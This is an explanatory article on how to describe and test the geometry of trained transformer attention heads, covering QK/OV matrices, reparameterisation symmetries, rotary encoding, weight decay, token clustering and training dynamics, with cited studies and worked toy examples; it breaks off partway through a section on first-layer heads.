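# Geometric Descriptions of Trained Attention Heads, and How to Test Them

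## What an attention head computes and what a geometric description of it says

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, and an attention head is the part of a transformer that moves information from one position in a text to another. Large models contain thousands of heads. Training sets each head's weights without anyone deciding in advance what the head will do, so researchers have to work that out afterwards. They often describe a head geometrically, for example by saying that it matches one direction against another, or that its output for a certain group of tokens falls in a certain region. A short account like this is a geometric description of the head, or a sketch.

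Geometry is a good way to describe attention heads because almost everything a head does is a projection or a dot product. But it is easy to read too much into a plot of a head's internal vectors, because the head's behaviour depends on some of the plotted features, while others could have been different without changing any output. Both kinds look equally real in the plot, so telling them apart requires the head's formula.

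### The computation of one head

A language model splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words, single symbols) and assigns each token a vector. It then keeps one running vector per position, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers pass information to one another through it.

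Let x_i be the residual stream vector at position i. An attention head has four weight matrices. W_Q, W_K and W_V project x_i to three much shorter vectors, the query, the key and the value. W_O maps a weighted sum of the values from different positions back to the length of x_i.

1. Projection: q_i = W_Q x_i, k_j = W_K x_j, v_j = W_V x_j.
2. Score: s_ij = q_i · k_j, the dot product of the query at position i with the key at position j.
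3. Softmax: A_ij = exp(s_ij / √d) / Σ_m exp(s_im / √d), where d is the number of entries in a query and the sum runs over every position m up to and including i.
4. Output: h_i = W_O Σ_j A_ij v_j, which the model adds to the residual stream at position i.

The weights A_ij make up the attention pattern. For each query they sum to one, and because the sum in step 3 stops at i, no position can use later text. For example, with two keys, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the query (2, 3) has scores of 2 and 3. Without the divisor √d, softmax turns these into weights of 0.27 and 0.73, so the output is roughly a quarter of the first value plus three quarters of the second.

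Substituting step 1 into the later steps makes the queries, keys and values disappear. The score becomes

s_ij = (W_Q x_i)ᵀ (W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j,

and the output becomes

h_i = Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j.

The QK matrix, W_Qᵀ W_K, turns a pair of residual stream vectors into a score. The OV matrix, W_O W_V, turns the vector at an attended position into what the head writes. Both matrices are large but have low rank. In the models that Elhage and colleagues typically trained, the stream had 768 dimensions and each head had 64, so a QK matrix was 768 by 768 but had rank at most 64.

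The QK and OV matrices do separate jobs, and Elhage and colleagues justify studying them apart with a thought experiment in which a model is run once to record every attention pattern, then run again with those patterns frozen. In a model built only of attention layers, the second run is a linear function of the input tokens, and the QK matrices affect it only through the recorded patterns. The OV matrix alone determines what a source token contributes, and the attention weight scales that contribution.

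This split causes errors in real models. In a one-layer model, a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The QK matrix relates "keep" to the current word and the OV matrix relates "keep" to the predicted word, but no part of the head handles all three words together. A description of a head therefore has to cover both what it matches and what it writes, and evidence for one does not carry over to the other.

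In real models, layer normalisation rescales each residual stream vector before step 1. Elhage and colleagues fold most of that operation into the neighbouring weights, but a scale factor that varies from vector to vector remains. A score computed from the raw stream and the QK matrix can therefore be off by a multiplier.

### Which parts of the geometry the behaviour fixes

Adding the same vector u to every key changes each score to q_i · k_j + q_i · u. The extra term is the same for every j, and softmax depends only on the differences between a query's scores, so the attention pattern does not change. In the toy case, adding (10, 0) to both keys raises the scores from 2 and 3 to 22 and 23, and the weights stay at 0.27 and 0.73. But the angle between the two keys shrinks from 90 degrees to about 6.

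Many transformers contain such a vector, a learned key bias. To test whether it matters in practice, Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, overwrote the key biases throughout two pretrained language models, RoBERTa and BART, with zeros, ones, tens, or random numbers between −5 and 5. Across 100 sentences, the models' final hidden states matched the originals to within 0.0001, a difference they attributed to rounding in the softmax. Overwriting the query or value biases in the same way changed some hidden-state entries by as much as 100. On a sentiment task, accuracy stayed at 96.4% with random key biases but fell to 70.1% with random query biases and 49.1% with random value biases.

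So cosine similarities among raw keys, or a key cluster's distance from the origin, may reflect an offset that has no effect. The shift also explains why Elhage and colleagues warn that QK entries are not comparable between queries. Each query can have its own constant, and they see no clearly right way to remove it by normalising.

The second freedom is larger. For any invertible d by d matrix M, replacing W_K with M W_K and W_Q with M⁻ᵀ W_Q (M⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse) leaves every score unchanged, because q_iᵀ M⁻¹ M k_j = q_iᵀ k_j. The QK matrix and everything downstream also stay the same. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves this as a short lemma, and *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) lists it with the softmax shift as an exact symmetry of attention. In the toy case, suppose M is the shear that sends (1, 0) to itself and (0, 1) to (1, 1). The query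 becomes (2, 1) and the scores are still 2 and 3, but the angle between the keys falls from 90 to 45 degrees. A stronger shear would make it arbitrarily small. Values have the same freedom, because W_O can undo any invertible change to W_V.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, draw the general conclusion that angles, lengths and cosines among keys are not properties of the function a model computes, because two sets of weights can compute the same function with different values for all of them. Choosing a different inner product does not help. If M multiplies every key by a constant c, any inner product between keys is multiplied by c², so only the zero inner product is unchanged for all c. Their practical example is KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys whose cosine similarity to other keys is high. They do not dispute that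 it performs well, but rewriting the weights with a suitable M can change which tokens it discards without changing any output of the model when run without KeyDiff.

Plenty does survive. For a given query, the ranking of the keys and the gaps between their scores stay put under both freedoms. So does any flat boundary between two groups of keys, in the sense that the transformed groups still have a flat boundary between them. Yao and colleagues also construct a distance between keys that a change of basis cannot alter. With Ω = E[q qᵀ], the average over the queries that actually occur,

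d(k_1, k_2)² = (k_1 − k_2)ᵀ Ω (k_1 − k_2).

This is the mean squared change in score when one key replaces the other. It depends only on the difference between keys, so the shared offset drops out as well. Two keys are close by this measure when the head's queries give them nearly the same scores, which is usually what people mean when they call two tokens "the same to this head".

Training produces one particular set of weights, and Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in those weights are real facts about that model. But they ask anyone who reports such an angle as more than a fact about one run to first show that it holds across random seeds and training runs, which they say researchers rarely do.

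### How rotary encoding and weight decay narrow the freedom

Many current models represent position by rotary encoding. The head groups the entries of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different speed for each plane. The score between two positions a distance τ apart becomes x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ R(τ) W_K x_j, where R(τ) is the combined rotation. A change of basis must now preserve the scores at every τ, so it must commute with every R(τ). When all the speeds differ, the only such changes are those that rotate and rescale each plane separately. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, and Yao and colleagues both reach this result. For a head with 64 dimensions, this restriction reduces the number of free parameters in M from 4,096 to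 64.

With rotary embeddings, the angles within a single plane are fixed, but the angles between whole keys are not. The planes can stretch by different amounts, and Yao and colleagues point out that this is enough to change any cosine. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that simple rescaling, such as doubling all of a head's queries and halving its keys, also still commutes with the rotation. However, adding the same vector to every key before the rotation can change the attention pattern, because the vector turns by a different angle at each position and so contributes unequally to the scores. The redundancy that Namazifar and colleagues proved holds for a rotary model only if the vector is added to the keys after the rotation.

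Bento shows that a description built from what remains can still be informative. His quantity ρ measures how much the rotation changes the QK matrix, averaged over a range of distances and divided by the size of the unrotated matrix. He computed ρ from the weights alone in four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters and compared it with how strongly each head behaves as an induction head. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The rank correlation ran from −0.55 to −0.74, so rotation tends to have little effect on induction heads, but a low ρ alone does not identify one. Bento concedes that ρ is sensitive to the constant that softmax ignores, and he relies on weight decay to keep useless components of the score small.

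Weight decay, a routine training measure that shrinks every weight a little at each step, narrows the freedom to change the basis of queries and keys. Doubling the queries and halving the keys leaves the scores the same but changes the total size of the weights, and therefore the penalty on that size. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) shows that W_Q W_Qᵀ = W_K W_Kᵀ at any point where training with a squared-size penalty comes to rest. The only changes of basis that generally preserve this balance are rotations and reflections applied to queries and keys alike, which leave every length and angle unchanged. Angles among keys would therefore have a definite meaning in a model that had fully settled under such a penalty.

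Two things weaken this for real models. Most language models are trained with AdamW, an optimiser that applies the shrinkage separately from the gradient step, and Kobayashi and colleagues could show the equivalence for AdamW only under simplifying assumptions. Large models also stop training before they converge. Their evidence is still fairly encouraging. In a small transformer trained with AdamW, the imbalance between paired matrices faded, and faded faster under stronger decay. In the heads they plotted from Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the rows of W_Q and W_K had mostly matching lengths. It is less clear how much decay also lowers the rank of the QK matrix. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the common setting of 0.1 reduced the rank noticeably, whereas *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that the matrix stayed near full rank at 0.1 and that halving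 the rank took a setting of 1.0. The rank affects how many directions a sketch has to cover, and so how much a split into singular vectors, ordered pairs of input directions, can leave out.

### A head small enough to draw

Mahajne and Moldwin (2026), in *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, trained a transformer in which every internal vector has two entries, so the vectors can be plotted directly, without projection. It has one layer, one head, a context of 8 tokens and a vocabulary of 12: the numbers 0 to 10 and "+". After a "+", the next token must be the most recent even number. After any other token, any token may follow. The training data were 2,000 sequences of 20 to 50 tokens, with "+" appearing at random about 30% of the time.

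They trained for 20,000 steps and tracked the rule error, the share of positions after a "+" where the model's top prediction is wrong. It began around 90%, about what random guessing among 12 tokens would give, and stayed there for roughly 7,500 steps while the training loss fell. They attribute the delay to the model first learning how often each token occurs and how "+" differs from the other tokens. Then the rule error dropped to nearly zero.

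The input to the head is a token vector plus a position vector, so 12 tokens and 8 positions give 96 possible inputs. In the trained model, the six even numbers are well separated at the top of the plane, the five odd numbers are close together in the middle, and "+" is far from both groups. The position vectors run in order from position 0 at the bottom to position 7 at the top, so each token appears as eight points in the same arrangement. Mahajne and Moldwin interpret the clustering of the odd numbers as a sign that the model has little need to tell them apart for this task.

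After projection, the queries of "+" form a tight line away from the queries of the numbers. Even keys lie towards that line and odd keys away from it, and later positions lie closer than earlier ones. Mahajne and Moldwin describe this partly in terms of closeness, but the distance between a query and a key does not by itself determine their score, and a change of basis can alter the distance without changing the score. Their other plots support the claim better because they use dot products and scores. One colours the plane by its dot product with a single "+" query. Another shows the scores of every "+" query against every key, arranged by token and position. Even blocks score consistently higher than odd ones, and scores rise towards later positions.

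Each input is the sum of a token part and a position part, so each score is also a sum, q · W_K(token) + q · W_K(position). For the head to follow the rule, the token part has to favour even over odd by more than the position part can gain from one end of the context to the other. Otherwise a late odd number would outscore an early even one. The token parts of the even numbers also have to be nearly equal, or a favoured 8 early on would outscore a later 2. Both conditions are inequalities that anyone with the weights can check, and the choice of basis does not affect the result. Mahajne and Moldwin describe the pattern in their score grids, which contain the values needed for this check, but do not give the margins.

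This head has no output matrix, so W_V alone serves as the OV matrix and the values lie directly in the plane of the residual stream. This removes the freedom to change basis in value space. The output network, a small feedforward network with 32 hidden units followed by a linear map, assigns every point of the plane a probability for each next token. In the upper half, "+" is the most likely next token and no number is much more likely than the others. The lower half divides into six zones, and in each of them one even number has nearly all the probability. Before attention, the inputs for "+" already lie in the lower half, while most of the number inputs lie in the upper half. The value vectors are in the same order across the plane as the zones, so adding the value of a 6 to a "+" moves it towards the zone for 6.

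Mahajne and Moldwin then follow one sequence, 4 1 + 4 6 9 5 +, from end to end. The first "+" gives its largest weight to the 4 at the start, and the last "+" gives its largest weight to the 6 rather than to the later 9 or 5. The head's output at each "+" is close to a copy of the value at the number with the largest weight. The sums land in the zones for 4 and 6, and the model predicts 4 and 6.

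They measured the rule error on held-out sequences, which shows that the model follows the rule but not how. The score grids are strong evidence about selection, because any context of 8 tokens takes the scores of its "+" queries from those grids. The evidence for their account of the write is an overlay of values on the decision map and the single traced sequence. They could have run a full check, because a model this small could process all of the roughly 36 million contexts of 8 tokens that end in "+". They also did not intervene on the model by removing the head, or by swapping one value for another to see whether the prediction moved to the neighbouring zone.

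They also trained only one model, with the default random seed, and all the plots come from it. They list this as a limitation and add that other seeds could show which parts of the geometry the task requires. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and animated the layout as it formed, but they give no measure of whether it had converged, that is, stopped changing materially, by the end. The training recipe does little to fix the angles. The model uses learned position vectors, so rotary encoding does not constrain them, and the weight decay was weak. At their settings, it would shrink an otherwise unchanged weight by about 18% over the whole run. A second seed could quite possibly solve the task just as well with the odd keys at a different angle to the even ones, although the scores would have to be in the same order.

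## Choosing the head, the checkpoint and the claim

Mahajne and Moldwin described a single head, and they had chosen its task themselves. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use as a test case, has 144 heads, and for most of them a researcher starts with no indication of what they do. Before sketching a head, the researcher has to decide which one to describe, on which inputs, at which point in training, and what kind of claim to make with the sketch.

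### Whether the head matters, and on which inputs

The usual first check is ablation, in which the researcher replaces the head's output h_i with its average over many texts, runs the rest of the model as before, and records how much the loss rises. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true next token. The average output is a better replacement than zero because later layers may depend on the constant part of the head's output, and removing it too would exaggerate how much the variation in that output matters.

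A large rise means that the model needs the head on those texts, but a small rise is harder to interpret because heads overlap in what they do. In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) cite earlier studies in which removing a substantial fraction of a trained model's heads had little effect on performance, though they do not measure this themselves. They solve a one-layer model in which the stages of specialisation can be followed exactly.

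In this model, each sequence contains L tokens of dimension D. Every token is random noise, but one also carries a signal made from a few hidden directions, and the layer has to output that token. Each head scores the tokens with one learned vector, and the layer averages the heads' outputs. When D is large, training has two phases. First, all the heads move together towards the average signal, which takes a number of samples proportional to D. Then they separate and align with different hidden directions, which takes about D log D samples. In a simulation with D = 10,000, two heads and ten tokens, the heads began moving together at around time 1 and separating at around time 10, where time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. When they separated depended on the random starting weights.

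Leftover heads do some harm in this model because softmax weights sum to one, so a head with no signal to detect still outputs an average of tokens, which adds noise. Sagitova and colleagues prove that ordinary softmax is generally suboptimal in their setting, and that a variant that can switch a head off by normalising across heads reaches the best possible error. The queries in their model do not depend on the text, so the timings should not carry over to language models. But a head whose ablation has little effect may never have specialised, or may have a near-copy elsewhere. Ablating it together with the heads most similar to it helps to distinguish these cases. A geometric description made before the heads separate could also be accurate for its checkpoint but miss what the head later does.

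The researcher next chooses which inputs the sketch covers. This was easy for the even-number head, because every possible context could be listed. For a language model, the researcher has to write down which tokens act as queries, which act as keys, how far apart they may be and what kind of text surrounds them. It is best to do this before looking at attention patterns, because someone who describes the head from texts found by searching for strong attention weights has selected the cases that fit. The researcher should hold back part of the set for testing, and also build a second set that differs in a known way, such as code instead of prose, for an out-of-distribution test.

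### Four kinds of claim

Four claims about the even-number head sound alike but need different evidence: (1) its odd keys lie close together, (2) each "+" gives its largest weight to the latest even number, (3) the model's prediction depends on the separation between even and odd keys, and (4) the head finds the latest even number and copies it.

Any of the first three claims can be true while the next one is false. Keys can separate along a direction that no query has a component along, so the separation doesn't affect the attention pattern. A head can have a perfectly regular pattern but write an output that later layers don't use. A model can depend on the even–odd separation while following a different rule, such as picking the latest number that appears in a memorised list.

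| Kind of claim | Example | Test it needs | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where vectors lie | Odd keys form a tight cluster | Distances that a change of basis cannot alter, measured on new inputs and compared with an untrained copy | A two-dimensional plot of raw keys |
| What attention pattern will result | "+" attends most to the latest even number | Scores predicted from the sketch alone, compared with the real pattern on held-back and out-of-distribution inputs | A few attention maps chosen as examples |
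| What the model uses | The prediction depends on the even–odd separation | Ablation of that direction, or substitution: give the head the value it would have for another input and check that the output changes as predicted | A classifier that can read "even" or "odd" from the keys |
| What algorithm the head runs | Find the latest even number and copy it | Replacement of the head by the stated rule, including on inputs where a rival rule gives a different answer | Low error on the task |

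A sketch is faithful if it reproduces what the real head does on the stated inputs. Only the second and fourth rows test this directly. The third row can show that a direction matters even when the full rule is unknown. This is often the most useful result a researcher can get from a large model.

All four kinds of claim also apply to a head at a particular point in training. People often say that a head has "converged", but this literature uses the word in two unrelated senses, one about how token vectors move through the layers of a finished model and the other about how weights change over training.

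### Clusters that form from layer to layer

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics*, treated the tokens of a text as particles and the depth of the network as time. They showed that with the same weights at every layer, the particles tend to cluster, and that the kind of cluster depends on the eigenvalues of the value matrix. The same group developed the idea in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023), and Rigollet (2025), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, surveys what has followed. The basic equation is

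dx_i/dt = P_i ( Σ_j A_ij x_j ), with A_ij = exp(β x_i · x_j) / Σ_m exp(β x_i · x_m).

Each x_i is a vector of length one, t is depth, and β sets how sharply attention concentrates. P_i removes the part of the update that points along x_i, so the vector changes direction but keeps its length. The equation replaces the learned query, key and value matrices with the identity. It also leaves out feed-forward layers and lets every token attend to every other, including later ones.

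Under these assumptions, each token moves towards the tokens it resembles. In three or more dimensions, almost every starting arrangement ends with all the tokens at a single point. For large β, the tokens first gather into several groups after a depth of order β. The groups then last for a depth that grows exponentially with β before they merge. An energy, essentially the average of exp(β x_i · x_j) over all pairs, rises throughout. The speed of the final collapse depends on where normalisation is applied. If all pairs of tokens have the same cosine ρ, then 1 − ρ shrinks like e^(−2t) when normalisation comes after attention, but like 1/t² when it comes before, as in GPT models and Llama.

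Rigollet's evidence from a trained model is histograms for ALBERT XLarge, in which the cosines between tokens move towards 1 from layer to layer. ALBERT uses the same weights at every layer, so its architecture is unusually close to the one in the theory.

*Part 1*, the first in a series of posts on the forum LessWrong that test the theory on trained models, reports a broader check. It covers BERT, four sizes of GPT-2 and two sizes of ALBERT, with prompts that include prose, source code and mathematical notation. Clusters formed in every model on every real prompt and persisted over runs of layers. In ALBERT-base nearly all pairs of tokens ended with a cosine above 0.9, while in ALBERT XLarge fewer than about 30% did after 48 passes. Contrary to the theory, the energy fell at some layer in every model, on every prompt and at every value of β, and collapse speed followed the largest eigenvalue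 of the value matrix rather than the number of dimensions. Unlike the identity matrix, learned value matrices can push tokens apart as well as pull them together.

The posts are self-published, and the author marks some of the timing results as provisional. The author also reports that an untrained ALBERT showed no clustering, and takes this as evidence that training produces the clusters. This inference deserves caution, because Rigollet's survey includes simulations in which tokens draw together in a transformer with random weights.

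Other work from 2026 changes the assumptions one at a time, and the picture becomes less uniform.

- Fedorov, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers*, add the randomness of untrained value matrices and prove that it prevents collapse to a single cluster. With two tokens, the pair can end up pointing in opposite directions.
- *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) treats the case where tokens see only earlier ones. Its simplified equation for a moving token is x′ = (1 − x²)(x − r(t)), with x between −1 and 1. A token above the moving threshold r(t) heads for 1 and a token below it heads for −1, so the outcome depends on how the threshold moves as well as on where the token starts.
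- Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi (2026), in *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers*, keep attention fixed and train only the feed-forward part. Tokens cluster early, stay clustered through the middle layers and can leave the clusters near the end. The evidence is proofs plus simulations of 64 particles in a plane, and Isobe and colleagues state that these are not measurements on pretrained models.
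- *The Role of Feed-Forward Layers in Transformer Dynamics* (2026) does measure trained models, namely nanoGPT, Pythia-410M and TinyLlama-1.1B. In some regions of the vector space the feed-forward layers outweigh attention. The result is preliminary, and follow-up experiments suggest that the regions are small.

A cluster in a plot of a head's keys may already be present in the head's input. If the residual stream at layer 20 has two tight groups of tokens, nearly any projection of it will have two groups as well. The researcher should therefore measure the grouping in the input first, and attribute to the head only what its QK matrix adds.

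### What gradient descent does to attention

Convergence in the second sense, over training, means that a head's stated geometry stays stable between late checkpoints. There are two theoretical reasons to expect heads to settle into something simple, though both come from very small models.

*Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (2023) is about a single attention layer that classifies inputs. The attention scores come from one trainable vector p, which plays the role of the query. For each input i, let k_i* be the key of the token that training ends up selecting. The theory compares p with the solution of

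minimise ‖p‖ subject to p · (k_i* − k_it) ≥ 1 for every input i and every other token t.

This is a support vector machine, a standard method for finding the flat boundary that separates two groups with the widest possible gap. As gradient descent continues, p grows longer, its direction approaches that of the solution, and the softmax puts nearly all its weight on one token per input.

If the keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the second is selected, the solution is p = (−½, ½), which gives a score gap of 1. Scaling p by c makes the gap c and the selected token's weight 1/(1 + e^(−c)). The paper counts attention as saturated when the selected tokens have an average weight of at least 1 − 10⁻⁵, which here requires c ≈ 11.5. The query's direction can therefore settle long before its length does, so a researcher who compares raw query vectors between checkpoints would see continuing change in a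 head that selects the same token every time.

The guarantee that gradient descent reaches the best such solution from any initialisation holds only for a single training input. The paper gives a counter-example with two inputs of two tokens each, in which two initialisations lead to different solutions. Language models also differ from the paper's setting. They train on billions of tokens with weight decay, which stops the length growing forever, and many heads are useful because they average several positions. The max-margin result makes "this head selects one token by a flat boundary" a reasonable first hypothesis, but a head can converge without fitting it.

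Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive how the scores and values of a single head push on each other during training. Let u_i be the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output at position i, and let b_ij = u_i · v_j. A positive b_ij means that attending to token j makes the loss worse. The gradient for the score is

∂L/∂s_ij = A_ij (b_ij − Σ_m A_im b_im).

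Training subtracts this gradient, so a score rises when its token is more helpful than the attention-weighted average. With weights of 0.27 and 0.73 and b values of 1 and −1, the average is −0.46. The gradients are 0.39 for the first score and −0.39 for the second, so attention moves towards the second token. Each value changes by −η Σ_i A_ij u_i, where η is the learning rate. This moves the value in the direction that helps the queries attending to it, with each query weighted by how much it attends. The token becomes more useful to those queries, so they attend to it more.

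Agarwal and colleagues argue from this that attention patterns settle before values do. Once every token that a query attends to is about equally helpful, the differences in the score formula disappear and the scores stop moving, while the values continue to change for as long as u_i is not zero. The formula also allows a pattern to stop changing because its weights have saturated. If the weights in the example were 0.01 and 0.99, the score gradients would fall to about 0.02, a twentieth of their earlier size, although the first token is just as harmful as before. A pattern that has stopped changing can therefore be a good solution, or one that saturated early and now barely responds to error.

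The direct evidence for early settling comes from a companion paper by the same group, on small Bayesian inference tasks. Attention maps looked unchanged late in training, while the values spread out along a curve and the model's probabilities kept improving. The experiments in the gradient paper do not measure when either part settles. The larger one compares two learning-rate schedules for a single head that predicts a sequence drawn from 8 symbols, with five seeds and 1,000 steps. A schedule with a ten times larger rate for the values reached a loss of 1.970, against 2.058 for plain gradient descent. But a uniform guess over 8 symbols has an entropy of 2.079 nats, and the plain runs finished with a predictive entropy of 2.077, so that baseline had hardly begun to learn. Agarwal and colleagues also list the absence of residual connections, layer normalisation and realistic optimisers as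 limitations. It is plausible that attention settles before the values, so a researcher should check the QK and OV sides of a head for convergence separately.

### Thirty-six small models and six public ones

Gupta, Nadkarni and colleagues ran the most thorough experiment on how query and key geometry develops (*Query Expansion and Key Specialization in Transformer Attention Geometry*, 2026). They trained GPT-style models to predict one character at a time, using the first 40 million characters of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The models had 4, 6 or 8 layers, four heads per layer and 4 to 8 million parameters. Every combination of the three depths, four random seeds and three ways of initialising W_Q and W_K was trained for 45 epochs, for a total of 36 runs. In the independent scheme, the two matrices start from separate random values. In the identical scheme, W_K starts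 as a copy of W_Q. In the disjoint scheme, each matrix starts with non-zero values only in columns where the other is zero.

Their main measure is the participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions a cloud of vectors really occupies. If the covariance matrix of the cloud has eigenvalues λ_1, λ_2 and so on, then

PR = (Σ λ)² / Σ λ².

Four equal eigenvalues give a ratio of 4, a single non-zero eigenvalue gives 1, and eigenvalues of 3 and 1 give 1.6. Gupta and colleagues computed the ratio for all the queries or keys in a layer with the four heads joined, so we can't tell from it what any single head did.

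All three schemes reached nearly the same validation loss (1.191 for identical, 1.197 for both disjoint and independent), with spreads of about 0.011 between runs. No pairwise difference was statistically significant. The final weights, however, still depended on how they were initialized. The average cosine similarity between W_Q and W_K fell from 1 to 0.45 under the identical scheme, and ended at 0.20 under the disjoint scheme and 0.19 under the independent one. This gap was 0.14 in the 4-layer models and 0.31 in the 8-layer models. Although a change of basis could alter this cosine, the same training recipe reached about the same loss with clearly different weights when it started from different initializations.

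Over training, the queries spread into more dimensions and the keys contracted into fewer. Averaging over the four seeds left 54 trajectories, one for each combination of scheme, depth and layer. The queries' ratio rose in 49 of them and the keys' ratio fell in 50. The difference between the two ratios trended upwards in all 54. The fall in the keys' ratio was weaker under the identical scheme, and in some layers the ratio rose. Among the 36 trajectories from the other two schemes, layers whose keys contracted more also had query–key score tables that used fewer dimensions (r = 0.84), and those layers had sharper attention (r = 0.77).

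Gupta and colleagues tested whether the keys cause the sharpening by changing the keys while training 8-layer models, with five seeds and 15 epochs per condition. The entropy of an attention pattern is low when a few positions have most of the weight. Effective rank measures how many dimensions the score table uses.

| Change during training | Validation loss | Attention entropy | Effective rank of scores |
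|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.207 | 2.19 | 9.7 |
| Reset the singular values of W_K to their starting spectrum every 100 steps | 1.216 | 2.29 | 11.1 |
| Shrink the singular values of W_K beyond the first 32 every 100 steps | 1.227 | 2.08 | 6.0 |
| Freeze W_K at its starting values | 1.217 | 2.60 | 10.8 |
| Freeze W_Q at its starting values | 1.220 | 2.55 | 9.4 |
| Start W_K equal to W_Q, then rotate W_K once after epoch 3 begins | 1.212 | 1.74 | 9.9 |

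In all five seeds, forcing the keys to contract sharpened attention, and preventing them from contracting softened it. This is good evidence that the key spectrum affects sharpness in these models, though the effect is modest. If the entropies use natural logarithms, the untouched models spread their attention over the equivalent of about nine equally weighted positions, and the models with forced contraction over about eight.

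Other rows fit this pattern less well. Freezing the queries softened attention nearly as much as freezing the keys, without raising the effective rank. The rotated models had by far the sharpest attention at almost the same rank as the untouched ones, although they started from the identical scheme and so are not a clean comparison. The key spectrum is therefore one of several influences on sharpness. All of these changes act on training, so they do not test whether a finished model uses the narrow key space. That would take ablation or substitution on trained weights.

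Gupta and colleagues then measured six public models at several checkpoints: GPT-2 small, Pythia at 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and SmolLM2 at 135 and 360 million. The gap between queries and keys, which had widened steadily in their small models, had a positive slope over training in only one public model, Pythia-70M, and in 17 of 116 individual layers. In GPT-2 small, which had the densest series of checkpoints, the gap rose sharply in the first several percent of training and then shrank as the keys spread out again. Gupta and colleagues conclude that their small models, trained for a short and fixed time, probably captured this early phase. The link from key dimensions to score rank to attention entropy was more consistent, appearing in GPT-2 small and all three Pythia models but in neither SmolLM2 model.

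The public models differ from the small ones in tokeniser, data, architecture and training length, so the comparison cannot show which difference matters. It does show that a claim can hold in all 54 trajectories and still fail in most models outside the experiment.

### How many checkpoints and seeds

One checkpoint is enough for a claim about one saved model. A claim that the head has converged needs at least three late checkpoints, because two give only one difference, which can't show whether the change is slowing down. Reasonable choices are the final checkpoint and those at about half and three-quarters of training. Many training schedules lower the learning rate towards the end, so neighbouring checkpoints from the last few percent will look alike whether or not the head has settled. A claim about how the geometry developed also needs a dense series from the beginning, since a sparse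 one could have missed the early rise in GPT-2 small.

The comparison should use the gaps between scores for the same tokens in the same texts, which determine where the head attends, and the outputs of the OV matrix, which determine what it writes. For a given claim, the head has converged if these change by much less than the margin the claim relies on. For the even-number head, that would be the margin by which even numbers outscore odd ones.

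Yao and colleagues' demand for several seeds applies to claims about training, such as "training produces heads that separate names from other words", but not to claims about a single trained head, such as "this head in GPT-2 small separates names from other words". If the researcher predicts the direction of an effect in advance, and chance alone would produce that direction half the time, three seeds would all match the prediction by luck one time in eight, and five seeds one time in 32. Five is therefore a sensible minimum for a yes-or-no pattern. A researcher making a general claim should also vary at least one part of the training setup, because more seeds of the same kind would not have revealed what Gupta and colleagues found by changing the initialisation scheme. The third head of a layer in one run may correspond to the first head in another, so the researcher has to match heads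 by behaviour before comparing their geometry across seeds.

Most large public models have only one training run. A researcher can make well-supported claims about such a model, and about its convergence if the developers released intermediate checkpoints, as they did for Pythia.

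## Reading an early head from the token embeddings

Heads in the first layer are the easiest to describe from their weights, because no earlier head has mixed information between positions. The input at each position is the token's embedding, the fixed vector the model assigns to that token, plus a position vector in models such as GPT-2. A researcher can therefore compute how the head scores any token against any other without running the model on a text.

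### The token-by-token score table

Elhage and colleagues multiply the embeddings into both sides of the QK matrix. If e_a is the embedding of token a, the score of query token a with key token b is

B(a, b) = e_aᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K e_b.

These scores form a table with a row for every query token and a column for every key token. A sketch takes five steps.

1. Normalise the embeddings in the way the layer does.
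2. Compute a query and a key for every token. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so the full table has about 2.5 billion entries, but the researcher can store the 64-entry queries and keys and compute any block when needed.
3. Subtract each row's average, which softmax ignores.
4. Group tokens that have similar rows and columns.
5. State the rule as an inequality between groups, such as "for every colour, the other colours outscore every animal", and count the exceptions.

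A few striking pairs among billions can turn up in a head that does something else most of the time, so the largest entries alone are not enough to establish what the head does.

Layer normalisation complicates step 1. McCormick (2025) searched the vocabulary for the tokens closest to each head's query pattern, and notes that the search works only after applying the layer's input normalisation to the whole vocabulary. Even then, McCormick's example "baseball" sequence gave few meaningful matches, so this kind of reading will probably fail for many heads.

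The correction is also approximate, because the model normalises the sum of the token and position vectors, while the table contains only tokens. In GPT-2 small's first layer, the scale factor stays between about 0.15 and 0.175, so one fixed value is off by at most 8%. Position vectors have a nearly constant length, about 3.35 after the first hundred positions, and are nearly orthogonal to the token vectors. The length of the sum is therefore close to √(‖e_a‖² + 3.35²), which gives a better estimate of the scale factor. Leaving bias terms aside, an error in a query's scale factor multiplies its whole row and doesn't change the ranking, but an error in a key's factor multiplies one column and can swap two keys with close scores.

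### Separating position from token identity

When the model adds a position vector p to each embedding, the score has four parts. O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, writes out the expansion, which in the notation used here is

s_ij = B(e_i, e_j) + B(e_i, p_j) + B(p_i, e_j) + B(p_i, p_j).

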